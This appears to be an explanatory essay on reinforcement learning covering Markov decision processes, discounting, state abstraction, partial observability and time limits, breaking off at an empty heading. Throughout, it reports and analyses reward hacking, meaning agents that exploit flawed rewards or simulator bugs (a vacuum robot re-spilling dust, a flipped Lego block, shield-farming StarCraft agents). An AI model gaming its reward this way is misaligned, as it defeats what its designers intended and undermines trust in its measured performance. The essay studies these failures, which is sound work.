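# State, discounting and long-term reward in reinforcement learning: why agents find strategies their designers did not intend

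## Reinforcement learning and the idea of an unintended strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical score. After each action, the agent's surroundings (the environment) change and the agent receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to learn from the rewards which sequences of actions raise the score, including sequences in which a reward arrives long after the action that made it possible. Engineers have used the method to train programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, to control plasma in fusion reactors and, more recently, to improve the mathematics and programming of language models after their initial training on text.

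The designer decides how to score the agent but not how it should act, so the agent can find a way to score well that the designer never thought of. Sometimes this is what the designer hoped for. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a stone on the fifth line of the board, where players learn from childhood to use the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that spectators suspected an operator's mistake, but the move helped to win the game. Other discoveries are worthless to the designer. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. Picking up the block and placing it is hard, so the arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised its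 bottom face.

The learning process does not distinguish between these two cases. Krakovna and colleagues place them on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable from undesirable novelty. The cases differ in how well each strategy fits what the designer wanted, and we need a formal model of the agent's problem to state that difference exactly.

### The Markov decision process

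The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state describes a situation on which the next situation and the reward depend. The name refers to the Markov property, the assumption that the present state predicts the future as well as the whole history would.

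A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Run a policy and it produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return of that sequence is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the value of the policy, J(π), is the average return over all the sequences it might produce, each weighted by its probability. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

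Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has three states: the room is Dirty, the room is Clean, or the robot is Docked, which ends the task. In a dirty room the robot can only sweep, which gives a reward of 4 and makes the room clean. In a clean room it can dock, which gives a reward of 3, or tip out its dust bag, which gives no reward and makes the room dirty again. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the room starts dirty.

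The policy of sweeping once and then docking has a value of 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7. If the robot instead sweeps, tips out the dust and sweeps again forever, it collects 4 at every second step, so the policy's value is 4 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.6561 × 4 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.81), or 21.05. Under a third policy, the robot tosses a fair coin in the clean room to decide between docking and tipping. Because tipping returns the robot to its starting state, this policy's value v satisfies v = 4 + 0.9 × (½ × 3 + ½ × 0.9v), which gives v = 8.99.

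To find the optimal policy one compares the actions state by state. Docking from the clean room is worth 3. Tipping is worth 0.9 times the value of a dirty room under the best continuation, which is 0.9 × 21.05 = 18.95. The optimal policy therefore makes the mess again every time, and docking would have to pay more than 18.95 before the robot had any reason to stop. (The discount factor matters here too: at γ = 0.5 docking wins narrowly, 5.5 to 5.33.)

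A policy's value can also be calculated from its visit counts, which will be useful later. A visit count is the number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with each occasion discounted by γ for every step of delay. The value is always the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count. The endless tipper has a visit count of 5.26 for sweeping and 4.74 for tipping, so its value is 4 × 5.26 + 0 × 4.74 = 21.05.

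### Written reward and intended reward

No one wants a vacuum cleaner to spread dust and collect it again. The numbers above use the written reward, which is the reward function that the training process computes. The intended reward is a function that would rank behaviour as the designer would. Suppose the designer would count each tipping of the bag as a loss of 5 and otherwise agree with the written reward. The visit counts stay the same.

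| Policy | Value under the written reward | Value under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep, then dock | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| Sweep, then toss a coin | 8.99 | 5.21 |
| Sweep and tip for ever | 21.05 | −2.63 |

Training that raises the robot's score in the middle column lowers its score in the right-hand column. This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which is behaviour that scores well on the written reward but badly on the intended one.

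The loop also occurs outside toy examples. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier, the designers rewarded agents for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. One of the game's races has shields that grow back. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the benchmark. He describes agents that could have finished off a unit of that race but let its shield recover and then shot at it again.

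Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why the intended reward may be unusable. The outcome may be too rare for an agent to learn from, as with winning the dungeon game NetHack, or too hard to put into a formula, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation. In either case the designer writes a similar function that is easier to compute, so the wrong function is seldom the result of carelessness. The intended reward then usually exists only in what the designer would approve or disapprove of, and nobody can plot it on a graph. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with small test environments that each have a second score, a performance function hidden from the agent, so that an experimenter can see when reward and performance diverge.

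An unintended strategy can come from a fault in the environment as well as in the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A reward for moving forward might have worked well enough with accurate physics, but the simulator allowed a movement that the designer had assumed was impossible. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the score was flawed or the environment was too loosely constrained, because designers repair the first kind by changing the reward and the second by fixing the simulator. They also grant that the boundary is fuzzy, which seems right because a policy's value depends on both the rewards and the transitions. The tipping robot, for example, could be fixed either by penalizing spilled dust or by sealing the bag.

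### Three causes of unwanted behaviour

An observer cannot tell what went wrong just by watching the vacuum cleaner empty its bag onto the carpet. The agent may not have learned enough to do well even by the written reward. The written reward may make this behaviour optimal. Or the agent may have learned a different goal, which matched the written reward during training but differs from it in other situations.

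*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching program, shows unusually clearly how similar the first two can look. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two other cells, each four steps from the start, are pits. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally gives a reward of −10, while every ordinary step gives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95.

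The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, the program adjusts the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the difference between the new evidence (the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the next state) and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. Value spreads backwards from the goal by about one cell per visit, but only after the agent first reaches the goal. To make sure it gets there, the agent takes a random action in 30 per cent of steps in this example.

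Students can edit the rewards, and in Jueng's experiment the pits give a positive reward. The grid is small enough for a computer to find the optimal policy for every setting, and the returns can also be calculated by hand. Walking to the goal gives a reward of −0.1 on each of seven steps and 10 on the eighth, for a discounted return of 6.38. Walking to a pit with reward R gives a discounted return of 0.857R − 0.285. The two returns are equal at R = 7.774, and Jueng's program found the same threshold by search. The optimal policy is to walk past the pits to the goal when R is below this threshold, and to head for the nearest pit when R is above it.

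With the pit reward set to +5, every training episode ended in a pit, and so did all ten runs of the trained agent. The agent was doing poorly by the written reward, since a pit was worth only about 4.0 and the goal was worth 6.38. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent kept stopping before it could discover anything better. A student would naturally mistake this for reward hacking, as Jueng admits to having done at first. With the pit reward at +20, the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this time that was correct, because no policy does better than the 16.86 a pit is worth.

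The two faults need different fixes. More exploration would send the +5 agent to the goal with no change to the reward, but it would only make the +20 agent choose the pit more reliably. Better training methods therefore remove failures of learning but expose errors in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues likewise warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses, so that the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer intended.

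Jueng's diagnosis depends on knowing the optimal policy, which nobody can compute outside small grids. A weaker check is often available. If the unwanted behaviour earns more of the written reward than the wanted behaviour does, the reward is at fault, whether or not the agent has found the best policy. The +5 agent does not meet this condition, but the boat-racing agent does, because it scored on average 20 per cent above human players by circling a lagoon to hit the same targets.

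Neither check will catch an agent that has learned a different goal, since this can happen even when the written reward is correct and the training is thorough. If the rewarding cell stays in the same corner throughout training, going to the reward and going to the corner are the same policy, with the same value. The difference appears only when somebody moves the reward.

### Hackable pairs of reward functions

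Given how easily a written reward goes wrong, one would like to know whether a designer could write one that is imperfect and still safe, in the sense that getting better at it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. Fix an environment and a set of policies that the agent might follow. Two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to that set if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

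J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy to another is an improvement under one reward and a deterioration under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. They can still be unhackable if the written reward gives two policies the same value and the intended reward does not. The first and last rows of the table show that the vacuum cleaner's two rewards are hackable.

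In another cleaning-robot example, from Skalse and colleagues, harmless and hackable simplifications of a reward look much alike. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 each. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because the loss from leaving out the kitchen can never outweigh the gain from cleaning a rewarded room. If only the attic is rewarded, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic scores above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. Giving every room the same reward can also be harmless or hackable, depending on the owner's values. If those values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a written reward of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the same written reward is hackable,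 because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, while the owner values them at 2.5 against the kitchen's 3.

Two uninteresting kinds of pair are always unhackable. In one, a reward function is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. In the other, the two functions are equivalent, meaning that they put all policies in the same order. The main theorem is that there are no other unhackable pairs over a rich enough set of policies. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither is trivial on the set of all stationary policies (those that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone), then they are equivalent on that set. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, in which one of the two functions has to be constant, and leaves out the equivalent pairs.

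The argument is easiest for policies that can remember the past. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable. Take one policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. At the start, the agent tosses a weighted coin and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture under each reward function rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum. Any other policy π therefore has the same value as the mixture with λ = α under the first function, and the same value as the mixture with λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

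A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, so its choices cannot depend on the earlier coin flip, and the proof for these policies uses visit counts instead. Each policy is treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so a reward function defines a direction in this space, and value rises as the point moves that way. If two reward functions define different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Such a step is possible within any set of policies that contains some policy along with all slight variations on its action probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using the slopes of the two value functions and extends it to agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment.

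Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds under two ways of considering only sensible policies. One admits only policies whose value is within some small margin of the best, and the other admits only policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem holds in both cases because each set still contains slight variations in every direction.

Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, does avoid this problem. For any intended reward, there is then a non-trivial written reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the intended reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. The two must tie before they change places, and with finitely many policies one can stop at the tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the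 original statement, that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, every non-trivial reward function increases in one direction or the other along the line, so any two rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders. The vacuum cleaner has only one decision to make, so its policies lie on a line, and the two columns of the table are therefore in exactly opposite orders.

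The exception no longer holds in the three-room example if the robot can randomise. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen was safe when it either cleaned a room or did not. But if it cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, it scores 0.6 by both the written reward and the owner's. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.5 by the written reward and 1.5 by the owner's. The written reward now favours the policy that the owner likes less. Learning agents commonly randomise, if only to explore. Even for deterministic policies, the result shows only that safe reward functions exist, not that the designer's is one of them. Proofs about a particular reward function tend to need far smaller sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves that a pair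 of reward functions is not hackable relative to a set of two policies, the optimum of the proxy (the written reward that stands in for the true one) and a reference policy.

### How likely and how severe

The theorem shows only that the set contains two misordered policies, and it does not show whether training will ever reach them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour that scores low on the written reward and high on the intended one, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Training a robot to wash dishes would not realistically produce that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. No hacking occurred in the other four, even though nearly any such proxy is hackable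 by the theorem.

The theorem also does not measure how much damage a hackable reward does. The three-room robot's reward, equal for each room, was hackable once the owner valued the kitchen at 3. Yet if the robot has time for everything, the policy that earns the most written reward cleans all three rooms, which is also what the owner likes best. Full optimisation would do harm only if the robot had to choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms. The vacuum cleaner's rewards are hackable under the same definition, but full optimisation takes its owner from 6.70 to −2.63. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring disagreements smaller than some tolerance, or weighting each one by the chance that training meets it. The second approach would need assumptions about which policies training is likely to reach, and the theorem makes none. I think the practical lesson is that a designer who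 wants a guarantee has to get it from limits on the policies or on the amount of optimisation, not from an almost correct reward function.

How often reward hacking happens then has to be found by observation, and the best-known observations are collections of examples. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 by April 2020, from earlier lists and from other researchers' contributions, ranging from flipped blocks to exploited simulator bugs. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, some of them successes like AlphaGo's, which together represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and told by the scientists involved. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out tests staged to see whether a system will misbehave, and prefer surprises that turned up while people were working on something else. The collections are therefore good evidence that the behaviour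 is real and occurs in many kinds of system. They cannot give a rate, because people report the runs that surprised them and nobody counts the rest. Even a full count would need to be sorted by type before anyone used it to calculate a rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, warns against combining the exploitation of a learned reward, the gaming of visible test cases and tampering with the software that runs the test into a single figure.

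## What the state lets an agent tell apart

The robot vacuum cleaner could always tell a dirty room from a clean one. Most agents have less information. Sensors miss things, and designers deliberately leave variables out of the agent's description of its situation, because each one multiplies the number of states it has to learn about. An agent cannot respond to a difference that its description leaves out, so it can only look for the best strategy among those that ignore the difference. That strategy may be far from what the designer intended, even if the written reward is exactly right.

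### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the function merges the two states and the agent has to treat them alike. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a restriction on policies. The agent can follow only those policies π for which

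φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π(a | s₁) = π(a | s₂) for every action a,

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies. If φ merges the states in pairs, 32 are left.

Sometimes an agent can treat different states as the same without losing information it needs. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) uses a standard test problem in which a simulated taxi drives around a five-by-five grid. The passenger waits at one of four marked places or sits in the taxi, and wants to go to one of the four places, which makes 500 states. The destination doesn't affect where the taxi should drive until the passenger is on board. The agent can therefore ignore the destination in the 400 states where the passenger is waiting. These merge in groups of four into 100 states, which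 leaves 200 in total to learn about.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five classes of abstraction for Markov decision processes (MDPs) by what merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, sets out the consequences for learning. The table below lists the conditions from strictest to loosest. Q is the return from taking an action and then following some policy.

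| Class | What merged states share | Is the best policy of the merged problem optimal in the original? | What Q-learning does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Rewards, and the chances of moving to each abstract state | Yes | Finds an optimal policy |
| Same Q under every policy | The return from each action, whatever policy follows | Yes | Finds an optimal policy |
| Same optimal Q | The return from each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Finds an optimal policy |
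| Same best action and value | A best action and the return from it | Yes | May never settle, but its highest entries still mark optimal actions |
| Same best action | A best action only | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

A small grid world from Walsh and colleagues shows how much the looser conditions can shrink the state. Its state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, plus a colour and a counter with d possible values each. One action raises the counter at a fixed cost of 1, and another raises the colour at a cost that grows with the present colour. Neither action is ever worth taking. An abstraction that preserves every optimal Q-value still has to record the colour, because the colour affects the cost of a useless action. X and Y are enough to preserve the best action and its value. X alone is enough to preserve just the best action, but solving the problem with the merged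 states then yields a policy that is suboptimal in the original.

### A game with four states

Merging states based only on their best action can fail because an agent also needs to know a state's value to decide whether to go there. Jong and Stone give an example with four states and no discounting. The agent begins in one of two equivalent starting states and makes two moves. On the first move, action A gives no reward and leads to a rich room, while action B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor room. In the rich room, both actions give a reward of 3. In the poor room, A gives no reward and B gives 1. The game then ends, so the agent's total reward is 3 if it goes to the rich room and at most 2 if it goes to the poor room.

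Action B is a best action in both rooms, so an abstraction of the "same best action" class may merge them. The agent can still follow an optimal policy, A and then B, but Q-learning will not find it. Suppose the agent opens with A in a fraction p of its games. Then B in the merged room earns 3 points in those games and 1 in the others, which averages 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. The agent has one set of entries for the merged room, so it adds the same future value to both opening moves. It estimates A at 0 + (1 + 2p) and B at 1 + (1 + 2p). B is ahead by 1 whatever p is, so the agent learns to open with B and earns 2 points a game instead of 3.

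The apparent reward in the merged room depends on the agent's policy, even though the room itself stays the same. B's average reward there is 2.8 for an agent that opens with A nine times in ten, and 1.2 for an agent that opens with A one time in ten.

The agent takes the early point even though the game has no discounting and the written reward ranks the strategies correctly. More exploration would have fixed the problem for Jueng's +5 agent, but it does not help here because B stays ahead of A for every p. Treating the rooms as separate states would solve the problem, and the "same best action and value" condition keeps them separate because their values are 3 and 1. Scoring whole games instead of single moves would also help, because A then B earns 3 and B then B earns 2. Walsh and colleagues therefore note that policy search, which compares policies directly, may still work where Q-learning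 fails.

The taxi's merged states also differ in value, since some passengers want a longer ride than others. This difference should be harmless, because nothing the taxi does before the pick-up affects the destination. In the four-state game, however, the agent's first move decides which of the two rooms it will be in.

Merging the rooms destroys the Markov property, because the merged room and the action B no longer determine the reward unless the agent's previous move is included. Allen and colleagues have another four-state example, in which the next state becomes unpredictable. Every transition in the original problem is certain. After two of the states merge, a given action from the merged state leads back to a particular state with probability 0.5 if the agent has been acting at random. When the previous abstract state and action are also known, the probability is 1. One extra step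 of history is not always enough. Another action keeps the agent inside the merged state, and if the agent repeats that action N times, it has to remember where it came from N + 1 steps ago.

A designer can define a Markov model of the merged problem by averaging the merged states in fixed proportions. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single abstraction then fits many models, one for each choice of proportions. In the four-state game the right proportion is p, which changes whenever the agent's policy does. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, because of this mismatch between the fixed and right proportions, an algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its mistakes in the original problem can make arbitrarily many in the merged one.

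### Small errors over long horizons

Two situations are seldom exactly equal in any of the five senses, so practical abstractions merge states that are merely similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much this can cost. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let φ merge two states only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent follows the best policy of the merged problem, its value V(s) from any state s falls short of the optimal value V*(s) by a limited amount:

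V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. First, merging can distort a Q-value by up to ε at each future step, and the discounted sum of these distortions is at most ε / (1 − γ). Second, the action that looks best may be worse than the true best by up to twice that amount, because its own value may be too high and the other's too low. Third, the agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1 / (1 − γ).

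The effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. The bound grows with the square of this horizon.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Largest possible loss | 200ε | 20,000ε |
| The same at ε = 0.001 | 0.2, or 2% of the highest value | 20, or 20% of the highest value |
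| Smallest ε at which the bound is useless | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last row follows from a remark by Abel and colleagues that the bound is uninformative once it reaches the highest value any policy could have. For an abstraction that merges states whose Q-values differ by 0.01, the bound gives a meaningful guarantee at γ = 0.9 but none at γ = 0.99.

Optimal Q-values are also hard to obtain, since computing them amounts to solving the problem. A designer may know only that the merged states agree to within ε in their rewards and transition probabilities. The bound for this case is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, the bound is about 180,000ε at γ = 0.9 and 198 million ε at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the designer has no guarantee unless the merged states agree to within about one part in two million.

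These are worst cases, and an agent will usually lose much less. Abel and colleagues also ran experiments in several simulated environments, where approximate abstraction made the problems smaller with limited loss of performance. Performance also depends on how one averages the merged states. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, found benefits in weighting them by how often suitable policies visit them.

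Losing the Markov property does not always prevent an agent from performing well, either. Marcus Hutter showed that some abstractions guarantee near-optimal performance even though the merged problem is not Markov. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends his result to abstractions that also merge actions. Hutter's analysis applies when the merged situations have similar Q-values. The rich and poor rooms do not, because action A is worth 3 in one and nothing in the other.

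### Observations and the agent state

So far the designer has chosen which states to merge, but an agent's sensors often merge them. It then helps to distinguish three things. The environment's state is the full state of the Markov decision process. An observation is what the agent receives at one moment. The agent state is what the agent retains and acts on, which may be just the latest observation, a running count, or a record of everything so far. A language model's agent state is mostly the text in its context window.

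*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the standard model for this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends the Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives these observations instead of the state.

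An agent that knows this model can keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state the environment might be in. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and the sum runs over all states s. The sum gives the chance that the action led to s′, and O gives the chance that s′ would then produce this observation. In one of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, an agent stands in a corridor of four cells. The third is the goal and looks different, while the other three look identical. Moves succeed 90 per cent of the time and otherwise go the wrong way. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each ordinary cell. After it has moved east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the easternmost cell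 is 0.736.

The belief state restores the Markov property, because no further detail about the past would improve the agent's predictions. The drawback is that the agent has to compute a new probability for every state at each step, and it needs an accurate model of the environment to do so.

### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when two situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent. For example, in the Tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door to the prize and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and when it does, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the doors at random and the problem starts again.

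Opening a door blindly earns −45 on average. If the agent has heard one growl on the left, opening the right-hand door averages 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again, for a reward of −1, is better. After two growls on the left and none on the right, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, and opening the right-hand door averages +6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls. The agent can do this by keeping a tally of growls, without calculating probabilities. When listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, so its tally must count higher.

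Without the tally, the agent cannot distinguish a first growl on the left from a second, though it should listen again after the first and open the right-hand door after the second. The sound that follows the opening of a door adds to the problem because it is random and gives no information about the tiger's new position. An agent that acts on the latest sound alone averages at best −6.5 when it opens a door after listening, and −45 when it opens one straight after opening another. Its best policy is therefore to listen forever, at −1 per step, and randomising its choices does not help. The agent with the tally averages about +1.1 per step.

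An agent that listens forever needs memory more than it needs a different reward. A designer might decide that the penalty for meeting the tiger is too high, and lowering it far enough would get the agent to open doors, but the agent would do so based on a single growl or a random sound.

In other problems a memoryless agent does gain by acting at random. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that produce the same observation. In each state, the right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is right. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that can see the state collects R at every step, for a return of R / (1 − γ). A memoryless agent that always takes the same action is right at most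 once and then gets stuck, so its return is at most R − γR / (1 − γ). An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step has an average return of zero.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, these returns are 10, −8 and 0. At γ = 0.99 they are 100, −98 and 0. Randomising is a large improvement but still leaves the agent far behind one that can see the state. This gap grows in proportion to R, so Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. A single bit of memory would nearly close the gap, because an agent that alternates between the two actions is wrong at most once and earns at least 8 at γ = 0.9.

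Q-learning will not find the coin-toss policy, because it learns one best action per observation. Singh and colleagues also prove that the values it learns depend on the policy the agent follows while learning, as the apparent reward did in the four-state game. A Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every state, but when states are hidden there may be no single best policy, because a change that raises the value of one observation can lower the value of another.

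However, these examples were built to make memoryless agents fail. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that such agents do fairly well in many partially observable problems, particularly when trained for total reward instead of one-step consistency. But finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### Time as a missing variable

The time remaining is easy to leave out of the state. Researchers usually train agents in episodes of limited length, often 1,000 steps, and reset the environment after each one. If the task itself ends at that limit, the number of steps left affects what happens next, so it belongs in the state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) found that designers of popular benchmarks had largely overlooked this.

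In their simplest example, the agent can stay put, for a reward of 0, or jump, for a reward of 1. Jumping lands it in a trap, where it receives −1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, for a total of 1, but an agent without a clock can't tell which step is the last. If it jumps at the first opportunity in a ten-step episode, it scores 1 − 9 = −8. If it instead jumps with some small probability at each step, it is more likely to jump two steps too early, for a total of −1, than on the last step. In any episode of three steps or more, its best policy is therefore never to jump.

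If an agent's state does not include the time, the end of an episode seems to happen at random in any state, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues point out that if an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the episode appears to end from that state with probability 1/T at each step. If the agent always leaves immediately, the probability appears to be zero.

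They also show how this misleads Q-learning, using a grid where reaching one goal earns 50 points, reaching another earns 20, each move loses 1 and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that cannot observe the time learns a value of 49 for a cell next to the larger goal. This value spreads to cells farther away but shrinks with each move, because a third of the updates come at the end of an episode. By their formula, a cell four moves from the goal still has a value of about 12, although no agent can make four moves in three steps. The agent therefore moves towards goals it cannot reach and loses a point with every move. An agent with a separate table for each time step learns to stay where it is when there is too little time to reach a goal.

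Pardo and colleagues then trained agents on 19 simulated control tasks with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training method. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved performance and made training more stable. The difference was largest at γ = 1, where agents that weren't given the remaining time often failed badly. In some tasks those agents performed as well at first but fell behind later, because they reached the time limit only once they had learned to survive that long.

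In Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot has to move forward, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward as time ran out. It gained some extra distance and fell over, but the fall lost it no reward because the episode was ending. One agent without a clock, trained at γ = 1, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for each time step it remained upright.

The final dive is correct if the designer wants the greatest distance in a fixed time. But if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, and set a time limit only to make training more varied, the dive is unwanted and the clock has made it possible. In that case, Pardo and colleagues leave out the clock and change how the agent learns from a timeout. When the robot falls, the update counts no future reward, as usual. When the time limit interrupts the robot, the update still includes the estimated value of the state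 it reached, as if the episode continued. An agent trained this way on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

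## What the state or the reward leaves out

Whether the hopping robot was better off with a clock depended on what its designer wanted, and the same is true of any variable a designer adds to the state or removes from it. All five classes of abstraction in the previous section compare states by their rewards, or by the returns and best actions that follow from those rewards. In practice, a designer can make this comparison only with the written reward. An abstraction can therefore discard anything the written reward ignores, even if losing it makes the agent do much worse by the intended reward.

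### A vase on the short path

Suppose a robot can reach a prize worth 10 by a two-step path through a spot where a vase may stand, or by a four-step path around that spot. Walking into the vase breaks it but does not slow the robot down. If a reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, with γ = 0.9, the short path returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the long path returns 0.6561 × 10 ≈ 6.56.

If the written reward covers only the prize, the vase affects neither the reward nor where the robot's steps lead. The states with and without a vase then meet the strictest of the five conditions, "same model", and the robot loses no reward if the designer merges them.

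Suppose the owner's intended reward includes a penalty of 5 for a broken vase. The vase breaks at step 1, so the penalty lowers the return of the short path by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, to 3.6. Under the intended reward, the robot should go around the spot if a vase is there and straight through if not. The two merged states no longer share a best action, so they fail even the loosest of the five conditions.

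Even with a penalty for breaking the vase in the written reward, the robot still cannot see whether a vase is present. If one is present with probability p, the short path returns 8.1 − 4.5p on average. The longer path returns 6.56, so the robot always takes the short path when p is below about 0.342 and never takes it when p is higher. A robot that sees the vase can take the short path only when the vase is absent, for an average return of 8.1 − 1.54p.

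The table gives the average return by the intended reward, which includes the charge.

| State | Written reward | Vase present 20% of the time | Vase present 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the vase | Ignores the vase | 7.20 | 5.85 |
| Includes the vase | Ignores the vase | 7.20 | 5.85 |
| Omits the vase | Charges 5 | 7.20 | 6.56 |
| Includes the vase | Charges 5 | 7.79 | 7.33 |

At 20 per cent, correcting only the state or only the reward saves no vases, so a designer who tried one correction at a time could wrongly conclude that the vase was irrelevant. At 50 per cent, correcting the reward alone saves every vase, but the robot also makes the detour when the spot is empty.

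### Real omissions

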